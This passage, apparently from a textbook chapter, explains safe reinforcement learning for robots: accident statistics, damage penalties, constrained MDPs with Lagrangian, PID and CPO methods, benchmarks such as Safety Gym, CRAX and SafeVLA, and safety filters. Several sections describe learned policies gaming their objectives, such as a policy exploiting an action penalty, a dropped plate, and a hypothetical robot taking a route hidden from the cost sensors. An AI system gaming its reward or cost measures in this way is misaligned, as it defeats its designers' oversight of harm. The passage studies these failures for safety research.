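A robot that takes many actions will probably have an accident even if each action is very safe. Suppose that every action has a one-in-100,000 chance of damaging something, and that the robot takes 20 actions a second. In an hour it takes 72,000 actions. The chance that all of them are harmless is

(1 − 0.00001)^72,000 ≈ e^(−0.72) ≈ 0.49

so the chance of at least one accident is about 51 percent. After ten hours it is 99.9 percent. To keep the risk over ten hours down to 1 percent, the chance per action would have to be about one in 72 million.

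It is hard to show through testing that the risk of an accident is as low as one in 72 million per action. If a robot completes N actions without an accident, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the risk per action is about 3/N. At 20 actions per second, supporting a claim of one in 100,000 would take a little over four accident-free hours, while supporting a claim of one in 72 million would take about 3,000.

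Some real projects are large enough that even a low accident rate would produce many accidents. For *Mastering Stacking of Diverse Shapes with Large-Scale Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lampe, Abdolmaleki and colleagues collected about 400,000 episodes on ten robot arms. Each episode lasted up to 20 seconds, with 20 actions a second, so the arms took up to 160 million actions in about 2,200 robot-hours. At one accident per 100,000 actions, that would mean up to 1,600 accidents.

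The calculation unrealistically treats every action as equally risky. Learners have most of their accidents early, and a bad policy can repeat the same mistake many times. When Smith and colleagues tried to train their Go1 without restricting its movements, its actions were too violent for them to collect even a small amount of data.

### Why a penalty is not enough

The obvious remedy is to subtract damage from the reward:

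reward = task reward − w × damage

A robot's reward can include a penalty for damage, with a weight w that sets how much the damage counts. But the robot usually has to cause some damage before the penalty has any effect. A household robot, for example, has to drop a mug before it is penalized for dropping one. If each action has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing an accident, a robot that takes 20 actions per second will have its first accident after 83 minutes on average.

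Smith and colleagues trained a network to predict which actions would make a simulated robot fall, and penalized the policy for taking them. The predictions took tens of thousands of steps to become reliable, too late to prevent the early falls. A fall often results from something the robot did several steps earlier, which makes the responsible action hard to identify. The same method had worked on a simpler robot in earlier research.

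Some harm also cannot be undone. Learning algorithms rely on many attempts under similar conditions, but a robot cannot try again with a glass it has broken, and a worn robot responds differently to the same command. Ibarz and colleagues report that wear on a gripper's fingers lowered their best grasping policy's performance by 5 percent in as few as 800 grasps.

If a risky shortcut gains g points per action and causes damage with probability p, the penalty deters it only when its weight w is greater than g/p. At p = 1/100,000, w must be more than 100,000 times g. However, a weight that large can make the penalty overwhelm the rest of the reward when minor damage is common.

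Penalizing falls heavily is likely to produce a robot that barely moves. For example, a robot learning to walk might average 1 point per attempt before penalties, fall half the time, and lose 20 points per fall. Each attempt would then average 1 − 10 = −9 points, while standing still would earn 0. A skilled walker that earned 50 points before penalties and fell 1 percent of the time would average 49.8, but a robot that stands still never gets the practice it needs to reach that level.

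Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem with a robot hand that had to press on a block with at least 5 newtons. They defined the impact m as the increase in measured force from one step to the next, and set the penalty to

m × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(2(m − 2)))]

The penalty is about 5 points if the contact force reaches 5 newtons in a single step, but only 0.6 if it gets there in five steps of 1 newton, so the formula favours gentle contact. However, touching nothing incurs no penalty, and the hand met the penalty long before it first earned the task reward. With the penalty alone, it reliably learned to avoid all contact. To make light touches worth trying, the team added a bonus for contacts with a small penalty that the hand had predicted badly.

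A reward term meant to improve safety can itself cause specification gaming. When Smith and colleagues added a common penalty for large actions to the reward of their simulated Go1, the policy earned a high return without walking forward. They had more success when they separately limited the policy to small movements at first and gradually allowed larger ones. With this limit, the physical robot reached 0.62 metres per second in about 80 minutes of training.

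### What teams have counted on physical robots

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a 12.7-kilogram Unitree A1 robot with a recovery controller that took over when the robot was close to falling. The robot learned an energy-saving walk in 45 minutes and a narrow "catwalk" gait in 29 minutes, both without falling. It fell fewer than five times while practising balance on two legs for 28 minutes. With most of the other methods, the robot could not complete the ten attempts needed for one policy update without falling.

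These runs were short. With no falls in 45 minutes, the true rate could still be as high as four an hour at 95 percent confidence. In the team's simulations, which used a heavier robot, about 2.5 percent of 13,600 catwalk attempts ended in a fall despite the recovery controller.

Fall counts from simulation also give an idea of how often a robot without such protection would fall while training on hardware, and how much time it would lose. *SafeExplorer* (2026) recorded 5,469 falls while a simulated Go1 learned a recovery policy over 5 million steps, or about 14 hours of robot time. That is a fall about every nine seconds. Smith and colleagues found that a real robot lost 5 to 10 seconds with each fall, so getting up again would have taken another 8 to 15 hours, even if nothing broke.

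Lampe and colleagues used an emergency stop that ended an episode whenever the force at a robot arm's wrist exceeded 20 newtons. On one set of objects, where the arm sometimes had to tip a block over, a trained policy without force readings triggered the stop in 30.2 percent of episodes. With force readings, the figure fell to 5.6 percent and the success rate rose from 43 to 78 percent. Because the stop responds only to force, these figures don't measure how often anything broke.

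Counts of human interventions are harder to interpret, because only some interventions prevent a collision. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), a small four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to walk in three separate runs. Two needed no help, and the third needed two resets because the robot got stuck in a corner. An earlier system had needed hundreds of interventions in one run. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) list the usual reasons for taking over from a robot arm. These include cases where nothing is in danger, such as when the arm hovers around one spot or drifts away from its target.

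Researchers have often feared damage from exploration without measuring it. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) warns that falls will quickly damage Minitaur's hardware. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), which describes about two hours of training on the same kind of robot, says more cautiously that too many falls will eventually damage it. Liu and colleagues also name hardware damage as a risk of exploration. None of these warnings includes a count of broken parts.

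The measured damage is more modest: frayed tendons, worn gripper fingers, and the ant robot's broken leg and worn feet. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports 38 falls of a two-legged robot on surfaces that included concrete. It reports only two hardware failures, which it attributes to loose screws and glue, and says the robot could usually be restarted within 5 seconds. The falls happened during testing, not while the robot was learning by trial and error.

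This record probably understates the danger for larger robots, because most of the robots were small or built to survive falls, and the teams stopped or restrained the most violent behaviour. A 12.7-kilogram robot whose body drops 25 centimetres releases about 31 joules. A 70-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops 90 centimetres releases about 620 joules and may land on someone.

### Computing damage in a simulator

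Ordinary simulators don't record whether a robot cracked a plate on the way to its goal. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds damage tracking to two existing simulators. Every tracked object, including the robot, starts with a health of 100. At each step the program subtracts any new damage, and at 0 the object is completely broken. If an object has several parts, its health is that of its most damaged part.

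For mechanical damage, the program splits the contact forces on a part into F∥, along the direction in which the part is accelerating, and F⊥, at right angles to it. The first mostly reflects blows and the second mostly reflects squeezing. It then computes

load = αF∥ + βF⊥

damage = Λ × max(load − threshold, 0)

The numbers α, β, Λ and the threshold describe how fragile the object is. A wineglass has α = 1, β = 0.5, a threshold of 15 and Λ = 100. A blow of 16 newtons exceeds the threshold by 1 and removes all 100 points, while a squeeze needs 32 newtons to do the same. The robot's threshold is 70, and each unit above it removes only 0.2 points per step.

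Heat and liquid also take away points once they pass a threshold. The robot loses a point per step for each degree above 40, and a laptop loses 5 points for each simulated drop of water beyond the first 20. Only one of the two simulators models temperature and liquids.

The benchmark has 32 household tasks, most of which offer a tempting but harmful shortcut. Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, without further training. These are six of its eight tasks, each with at most 30 episodes:

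| Task | Completed | Completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Move an item from the counter to the microwave | 20% | 20% |

A success rate alone would make GR00T look competent at four of these tasks. The safe rate is strict, however, because any damage counts against the robot. Pushing the microwave slightly past its threshold for one step lowers its health by about a point, which an owner might never notice. But average health in the microwave-door task was 34 out of 100, which means many of the violations there were not slight.

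The team also trained policies with a penalty for damage. In one task, a robot arm holding a plate had to place it on a counter. With the task reward alone, the arm learned to drop the plate, which was the fastest way to reduce the distance to the target. Almost none of its attempts were safe, compared with more than 80 percent when it was trained with the penalty. Further training with the penalty also raised the safe success rate for moving a cup of water from 20 to 100 percent.

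The penalty worked here under two favourable conditions. The robot could break any number of simulated plates during 100,000 training steps, and its reward depended on the distance to the target at every step, so holding still reduced its reward. Huang's robot hand had no such incentive to move.

A test on a physical arm compared two policies that had learned from human demonstrations in the simulator, not by trial and error. The first learned from demonstrations that people recorded without seeing the health scores. The second learned from a larger set after the team had removed every episode in which an object's health fell below 95. Each policy made 20 attempts, half at shelving a cereal box and half at pouring water. The unfiltered policy behaved unsafely in 75 percent of its attempts, for example by spilling water on a laptop or toppling a bottle, and the filtered policy did so in 15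 percent. Completion rates were similar, at 70 and 75 percent.

This is good evidence that the scores can separate careful from careless behaviour, at least on two tasks. It does not show that a real wineglass breaks at 16 newtons, since users set the thresholds by hand and the team describes the formulas as approximations. The mechanical formula also has no term for the length of a time step, so halving the step would roughly double the damage from the same long squeeze unless the user adjusted Λ. A false contact, like the ones that threw cans out of baskets, could also register as a violent blow.

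## Training under a budget for harm

A penalty for damage combines harm and success in one number, so the designer has to decide before training how much reward to subtract for a broken plate. The designer can instead record harm as a separate number, the *cost*, and limit it. The standard framework for this is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

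### A limit in place of a price

At every step the robot receives both a reward and a cost. The cost might be 1 if the robot touches something fragile and 0 if it does not. Alongside its average return J(π), each policy therefore has an average total cost:

J_C(π) = average of (c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …)

Training then looks for the policy with the highest J(π) among those that satisfy

J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the budget. A problem can also have several kinds of cost, each with its own budget.

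Suppose a delivery robot can choose between two routes. The fast route passes a shelf of glassware and gives a reward of 10 and a harm of 4. The slow route gives a reward of 6 and no harm. The budget limits average harm to 1. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its average reward is 6 + 4p and its average harm is 4p, so p can be at most 0.25. Since the reward rises with p, the best policy takes the fast route 25 percent of the time, for an average reward of 7.

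No fixed penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. With a penalty of w per unit of cost, the fast route is worth 10 − 4w and the slow one 6. If w is below 1, the robot always takes the fast route, and its cost is four times the budget. If w is above 1, it always takes the slow route and earns one point less return than the budget allows. If w is exactly 1, every mixture of the two routes is equally good, including those that exceed the budget.

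The value 1 is the *Lagrange multiplier* of this problem, the rate at which the best achievable return rises with each extra unit of permitted harm. With a budget of 2 instead of 1, the robot could take the fast route half the time and earn 8 instead of 7.

Designers of real tasks don't know the right penalty weight in advance, and a wrong guess can leave the robot unsafe or unable to learn the task. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle, although the safe area was narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned plenty of reward but spent far too much time outside the safe area. With a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody can calculate the right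 weight from a safety requirement before training. A budget is easier to choose because it has meaningful units, such as the number of steps per episode in which the robot touches glass.

### Adjusting the price during training

The *Lagrangian method* starts with a guess at the price, λ, and corrects it as the robot learns. It combines return and cost into

J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

and repeats three steps:

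1. Run the current policy for some episodes and measure its average cost.
2. Add α × (average cost − d) to λ, where α is a small positive number. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.
3. Improve the policy slightly, using reward − λ × cost as the reward.

λ rises when the robot exceeds its harm budget, which increases the penalty for harm, and falls when the robot is under budget. The process can settle only if harm equals the budget, or if the robot stays under budget with λ at zero.

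The two routes show what can happen before it settles. Let α be 0.1, and assume that the policy switches completely to whichever route is currently worth more, or to the slow one if they tie:

| Round | λ | Route | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 4 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | Fast | 4 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Fast | 4 | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | Fast | 4 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | Slow | 0 | −0.1 |
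| 6 | 1.1 | Slow | 0 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 1.0 | Slow | 0 | −0.1 |
| 8 | 0.9 | Fast | 4 | +0.3 |

After round 8, λ is back at 1.2, and rounds 5 to 8 repeat forever. The robot takes the fast route in one round out of four, so its average cost over each cycle is 1. But each round's policy has a cost of either 4 or 0, and the robot was over budget in all of the first four rounds.

### Why the cost oscillates and how to damp it

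A neural network changes gradually, so in practice the cost swings more smoothly than in the table. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace these swings to the rule for updating λ. λ is a running total of how far the cost has been over or under budget, except that it can't fall below zero. It keeps growing as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is falling fast. λ therefore peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit, and the strong penalty pushes the cost well below it. Then λ shrinks until the cost climbs back to the limit, when the penalty is at its weakest, so the cost overshoots again.

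The equations resemble those of a weight on a spring, with the limit as the resting point. If there is little friction, the weight swings for a long time.

Control engineers call a correction based on a running total *integral control*, and they usually add two other terms to it. The result is a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which Stooke and his co-authors applied to the multiplier:

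λ = K_P × (J_C − d) + K_I × (running total) + K_D × (rise in J_C since the last round)

If the formula gives a negative number, λ is zero. The last term is zero whenever the cost has fallen. The designer chooses the three K's, which are constants.

The proportional term lets the penalty ease off early. Suppose the budget is 25, K_P is 0.1, K_I is 0.01, K_D is zero and the running total stands at 100. The cost is 45 in one round and 30 in the next:

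| Cost | Running total | λ from the running total alone | λ with the proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 120 | 1.20 | 3.20 |
| 30 | 125 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

With the running total alone, the penalty rises slightly in the second round, even though the excess has fallen by three quarters. With the proportional term added, the penalty starts much higher and then falls by almost half. The derivative term responds when harm is rising, even before the harm reaches the limit.

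Stooke and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. One, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, had to press buttons while avoiding hazards. Its cost oscillated with the ordinary method, and the proportional term damped the oscillations at all four budgets, from 50 to 200. Updating λ faster also suppressed them, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the same task.

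### Constrained Policy Optimization

With the Lagrangian method, only the final policy is supposed to respect the limit. Achiam's team designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) so that every policy during training would also respect it, at least approximately.

The difficulty is that the algorithm has to predict what a new policy will cost before the robot tries it. The available data come from the old policy, so predictions are reliable only for policies that behave similarly. CPO therefore searches within a *trust region*, the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most a small number δ. Let Δ be the change in the network's weights. The algorithm looks for the Δ that makes

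g · Δ

as large as possible, subject to

(J_C − d) + b · Δ ≤ 0

½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ

The vectors g and b contain the slopes of return and cost with respect to each weight, and the matrix H measures how strongly changes in the weights alter the robot's behaviour. The first condition is the *linearized* cost limit, which treats cost as if it changed at a constant rate near the current policy. The second is the trust region, which is shaped like a stretched ball. The cost limit cuts through the ball along a flat plane, and CPO takes the best step on the permitted side. If the current policy is so far over budget that the whole ball lies on the wrong side, CPO takes a step that only reduces cost. It calculates a new multiplier for every update instead of keeping a running total, which could lag behind.

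Achiam and colleagues proved that after an exact update of this kind, before any linear approximation, the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

ε is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, that results from letting the new policy choose a single action before returning control to the old policy.

This guarantee is weak. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400ε. If the robot can incur a cost of at most 1 per step, its discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the formula rules out nothing once ε is larger than about 0.07.

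The same mathematics yields a stricter update that never breaks the limit if the first policy respects it, but its steps may be too small to be useful. CPO gives up that guarantee to learn faster. In practice it is even less certain to stay within the limit, because it uses linear approximations and estimates their slopes from a limited number of episodes. The team partly made up for this by adding a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned estimate of the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state.

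In the team's own simulations, CPO kept the cost close to the limit for a simple point robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. A Lagrangian version did worse during training. On the circle task, it kept the four-legged robot's cost near the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and its cost shot up faster than the multiplier could adjust.

### Safety Gym and its successors

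CPO did not do as well on a larger set of tests, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which was for several years the standard benchmark for learning under cost limits. Three simulated robots (a point, a car and a four-legged walker) each attempt three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box. Each pairing of robot and task has two difficulty levels with hazards, which makes 18 environments. The robot usually incurs a cost of 1 for every step when it does something unsafe, such as entering a marked area or touching a fragile vase. The layout changes in every episode, so the robot can't memorize a safe path.

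Ray and colleagues compared several algorithms on the full set, with three training runs per environment. PPO and TRPO are common reinforcement learning algorithms. The numbers are relative to PPO without any limit:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
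| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The simpler Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit by the end of training but lost most of the return, while CPO kept most of the return but stayed far over the limit. The result is credible partly because Achiam worked on both studies and had good reason to want CPO to do well. The last column, which shows harm per step during training, matters most for a physical robot. Even the methods that ended close to the limit caused roughly a quarter as much harm per step as PPO with no limit.

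Later benchmarks are larger and faster. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the main successor to Safety Gym. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs the whole simulation on a graphics processor. Its full evaluation took two weeks on one chip, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would have taken close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. CRAX has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. In one, a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling, and in another a spider-like robot has to walk with some of its legs off the ground.

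The team trained each method ten times per task for 500 million steps. A final policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. A method won one of the 24 task levels if it earned the highest reward among the safe ones. Some of the results were:

| Method | Task levels where it was safe | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 12% | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 50% | 1 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 96% | 2 |
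| PPO with a PID multiplier | 79% | 1 |
| FOCOPS, a trust-region method | 83% | 6 |
| P3O, which raises the penalty after violations | 71% | 8 |

The fixed penalty shows the problem with guessing how heavily to penalize harm. It was safe in 88 percent of the tasks at the easiest level and only 25 percent at the hardest. The ordinary Lagrange multiplier was the most reliable method but rarely earned the most reward. The PID version was less safe than the ordinary one, though this comparison covers only final policies, and the PID controller is mainly meant to reduce violations during training.

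The rankings also depend on settings unrelated to safety. In the box-pushing task, changing one general setting of PPO raised the reward of three methods from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. Tomilin and colleagues also tried to train robots from camera images instead of exact measurements. In five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful, including PPO without a limit. In the other three, the robots earned less reward and had more trouble staying within budget.

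### A budget for a vision-language-action model

The networks in these benchmarks are small and trained from scratch. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the Lagrangian method to a vision-language-action model that had already learned household tasks from demonstrations. A simulated robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both, in homes drawn from a set of 150,000 computer-generated scenes.

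The team defined five kinds of unsafe event, each with a cost of 1:

- colliding in a tight corner
- hitting an object that the robot saw earlier but that is now out of view
- disturbing fragile objects near the target
- knocking down something in a precarious position, such as a knife at the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

The team compared SafeVLA with FLaRe, an existing method that continues training the same kind of model for task success alone, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts the costs from the reward. They set SafeVLA's budget at 20 percent of the cost incurred by FLaRe's final policy. For finding objects, the budget was about 2.3 per episode.

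| Task | FLaRe: success, cost | FLaRe with penalty: success, cost | SafeVLA: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

SafeVLA's total cost over the three tasks was 84 percent lower than FLaRe's, and its average success rate was about 3 points higher. The team also tried a range of fixed penalties, but none that met the budget reached SafeVLA's success rate.

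This is strong evidence that a budget can make a large model safer without making it less useful, at least in simulation. The results also depend heavily on the training scenes. When the team trained the robot in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, its average cost for finding objects was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and its success rate was 64.5 percent.

A policy that meets its budget in training can exceed it when conditions change. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours, the lighting, the materials, or all three at once, the cost of finding objects was between 2.5 and 3.2, above the budget of 2.3. For the combined task, new colours raised the cost to 15.3. These costs are still far below FLaRe's under normal conditions.

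The team also used GPT-4 to find five more kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as getting stuck in doorways. SafeVLA's total cost on these was 0.5, compared with 11.1 for FLaRe. The original five categories already covered more than 95 percent of the new events, so this result is less impressive than it looks. The team also ran the policy for picking up objects on a physical two-armed robot, which avoided obstacles, but they don't report how often it succeeded or collided with something.

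### What a limit on the average permits

In the example with the two routes, the best policy has a cost of 4, four times the budget, in a quarter of its episodes. Its average cost still meets the limit exactly, because the other episodes cost nothing. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the cost stands for. A budget of 0.01 broken plates per episode would allow 4,000 broken plates over the 400,000 episodes that Lampe's team collected for block stacking. An average is a poor way to limit irreversible harm. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, stress that a robot's mistakes can be irreversible, and give the example of a misapplied surgical tool.

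One reply is to put the limit on something other than the average. Ray's team lists several options. A *chance constraint* limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds some level. A limit on the *conditional value at risk* applies to the average cost of the worst episodes, for instance the worst tenth. The strictest kind of limit applies to every single episode. For the two routes, these limits would allow:

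| Limit | Most often the robot may take the fast route | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 1 | 25% | 7 |
| At most 5% of episodes cost more than 1 | 5% | 6.2 |
| The worst tenth of episodes cost at most 1 on average | 2.5% | 6.1 |
| No episode costs more than 1 | Never | 6 |

A designer can also limit the expected harm from the action in each state separately, so that a robot can't offset risky actions near glassware with safe ones in an empty corridor.

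Stricter limits are harder to learn because they depend on rare events. A batch of 100 episodes contains only one example of the worst 1 percent. Setting a strict limit also doesn't ensure that training will meet it. Sauté, one of the methods in CRAX, adds the remaining budget to what the policy observes and is intended to keep nearly every episode within the limit. It met the less strict limit on average harm in only 25 percent of the task levels.

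Like a penalty, these limits don't prevent harm early in training. SafeVLA usually needed about a million steps to get under budget on the object-finding task. At one step per second, that would be more than eleven days of operation over the limit. One solution is to do this part of the training in simulation, as nearly all of these studies did. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model under a cost limit inside a learned video simulator, which predicts both progress and the risk of a collision. The robot causes no real damage while it learns, but the policy depends on how accurately the simulator predicts collisions.

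### When the cost function misses the harm

A budget controls only the harm that the cost function records. SafeVLA's costs came from the simulator's exact records, which a physical robot lacks. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a vision-language model to score safety from camera images, so nobody has to label costs by hand. It also estimates where the robot can still stay safe, then pursues reward there and concentrates on recovery near the edge, rather than constantly trading reward against cost. Compared with SafeVLA, it reduced cost by 57 percent on average and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. However, a model that judges images can misjudge danger, as it can success.

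Even an accurate count of events can be a bad measure of harm. SafeVLA counts bumping into a door the same as knocking a knife off a table. Zhang's team chose this for simplicity and agrees that real use would require weighting events by severity. A single budget for the total also lets the robot trade one kind of harm for another, which separate budgets would prevent. Damage scores like those of Balaji and colleagues are a finer measure if their thresholds are right.

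Some cost functions assign a lower cost to more harmful behaviour. If touching a pillar costs 1 per step, as it does in Safety Gym, a robot that leans gently against it for ten steps incurs a cost of 10, while one that rams it and bounces off incurs 1. Discounting also shrinks the cost of late accidents. With γ = 0.99, an accident 500 steps into an episode adds only 0.0066 to the total, so a discounted budget of 0.01 would allow one in every episode. Ray's and Tomilin's teams both count later steps in full when they compare policies.

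Training can exploit such gaps just as it exploits a faulty reward. Suppose the example also has a third route, which earns 9 and does as much harm as the fast route but runs behind a wall where the sensors record no cost. The policy with the highest return within the recorded-cost budget now takes the hidden route 75 percent of the time and the fast route 25 percent of the time. Its average return is 9.25 and its recorded cost is 1, exactly on budget, but its true cost is 4 in every episode. A stricter budget would not help, because even with a budget of zero, the robot would always take the hidden route and the true cost would still be 4.

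Well-documented cases of robots gaming a cost function are much harder to find than cases of gamed rewards. The closest is the anecdote about the vacuum cleaner without a rear bumper, but there the penalty for collisions was part of the reward, not a separate cost function. Safety Gym's cost function has a deliberate gap, since the robot can hit a vase at no cost in the first level of the goal task. The argument that costs can be gamed therefore rests mostly on theory and on the close similarity between costs and proxy rewards.

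Ray's team discusses the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying behaviour from the reward to the cost. They answer that people can teach a robot costs by example, as they can rewards, and that prohibitions may carry over between tasks better than goals do. A rule against hitting people applies whether the robot is assembling furniture or washing dishes, so designers could test and improve one cost function over many projects. The team presents this as a conjecture. It is plausible, but any gap in a widely shared cost function would affect every robot that trains on it.

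*VLSA* (2025) instead criticizes methods like SafeVLA for acting only during training, which would be a limitation even if the cost function were perfect. Once the robot is at work, its safety depends on what the network has learned, and nothing checks an action before the robot carries it out.

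## Overriding unsafe actions before they are carried out

A *safety filter* checks each action before the robot carries it out, so it can prevent even the first accident, which a cost budget cannot do. The robot, the filter and the learning algorithm work in a loop:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts whether the action could lead to an unsafe state, either immediately or later.
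3. If the action looks safe, the robot carries it out. If not, the filter substitutes another one.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the result.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the filter as a function φ. When the policy proposes action a in state s, the robot carries out φ(s, a). A filter is called perfect if its output always leaves the robot in a state from which it can stay safe forever, and if it never changes an action that was already safe. Real filters miss some dangers, block some harmless actions, or both.

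### Fixed limits, simple rules and a person at the controls

Much of the protection in laboratories is simpler than this. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) gives three examples. A trained pilot stood ready to take over a learning helicopter, a car practised power slides on an empty test track, and an acrobatic quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) flew inside a safety net. Robot arms can have limits on position and force, such as the 20-newton emergency stop that Lampe's team used for block stacking. These measures need almost no computation, but a force limit reacts only after the arm has touched something. Fisac and colleagues add that handing control to a pilot often causes accidents.

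A person who intervenes can also help the robot learn. In HIL-SERL, a method for training robot arms on hardware, an operator watches the arm and steers it out of dead ends and unsafe positions. The corrected movements become training data. The work is tiring, and the operator has to be there throughout.

Liu and colleagues replaced the operator's interventions with geometric rules, in a system called AutoSERL. A person first demonstrates the task once, keeping the arm well away from obstacles. During training, a program compares the gripper's position with the demonstrated path and applies four rules:

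- If the gripper is more than 2 centimetres from the current section of the path, a motion planner moves it to the nearest point there.
- The program skips this correction if it would pull the arm back to an earlier part of the path.
- If the arm makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the object, it returns to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
- Once the policy completes an episode with fewer than 10 interventions, the program stops intervening altogether.

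The team trained physical robot arms on six tasks and tested the finished policies with the rules switched off. On five of the tasks, which involved inserting plugs and hanging up objects, AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 attempts. An otherwise similar method without interventions succeeded in 0 to 20 attempts, although it had 20 demonstrations and the same training time of 8 to 35 minutes. AutoSERL also reached a perfect success rate at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks.

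The rules therefore seem to guide learning about as well as a human operator does, at least when the objects start in the same places every time. A person still had to mark each success. The comparisons measure success and training time, but not how many collisions the rules prevented.

### Four ways to look further ahead

A limit on position takes no account of speed. An arm that moves quickly toward the edge of its permitted area may be unable to stop when it gets there. Four kinds of filter predict the robot's later motion:

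| Filter | What the designer supplies | What the computer works out | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Formal rules and a rough model with finitely many states | Which actions can never force a violation | The world behaves in a way the model excludes |
| Control barrier function | A formula for the safety margin and a model of the robot's motion | The closest action that preserves enough margin | The formula or the model is wrong |
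| Reachability analysis | Equations of motion and limits on disturbances | All states from which the robot can stay safe | The robot has too many joints, or a disturbance exceeds its limit |
| Learned recovery policy | Examples of danger, or practice in simulation | An estimate of risk and a way back to safety | The robot enters a state unlike those in its training |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates shields with a hot-water tank. The learning program opens and closes a valve, and its goal is to save energy. The tank must never run dry or reach its capacity of 100 litres, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The designer knows only that an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second and that up to 1 litre per second flows out.

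A computer turns the rules and this rough model into a game with 602 states. One player sets the valve, while the other chooses the flow within the allowed range and tries to cause a violation. The computer finds every state from which the valve player can always prevent a violation, and the shield blocks any action that could lead outside this set. For example, it forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so opening the valve at 94 litres could fill the tank.

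Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could force a violation afterwards. The model can leave out anything the rules don't depend on, such as how energy use varies with the water level. The guarantee holds only while the real tank fits the model, so if 3 litres per second flowed in, the shield could let the tank overflow. A shield for a robot arm needs a finite model that covers everything the arm might do and is still small enough to solve, which is hard when the joints move continuously.

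### The distance needed to stop

A *control barrier function* is a formula, h, for the safety margin. It is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. For a robot driving straight toward a wall, a suitable formula is

h = distance − speed² / (2 × maximum braking)

The last term is the distance the robot needs to stop. At 2 m/s, with maximum braking of 2 m/s², it needs 1 metre. If the wall is 1.2 metres away, h is 0.2. If the robot continues at full speed for 0.1 seconds, it covers 0.2 metres and uses up the margin. The filter must then brake as hard as possible, and the robot stops just as it reaches the wall.

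Barrier filters usually step in earlier and more gently. They require the margin after each step to be at least a fixed share ρ of the margin before it:

h(next) ≥ ρ × h(now)

If ρ is 0.5, the margin can shrink only from 0.2 to 0.1 in the first step, so the robot can't continue at full speed. The filter chooses the allowed action closest to the one the policy proposed, which here means braking at about 1 m/s², half the maximum.

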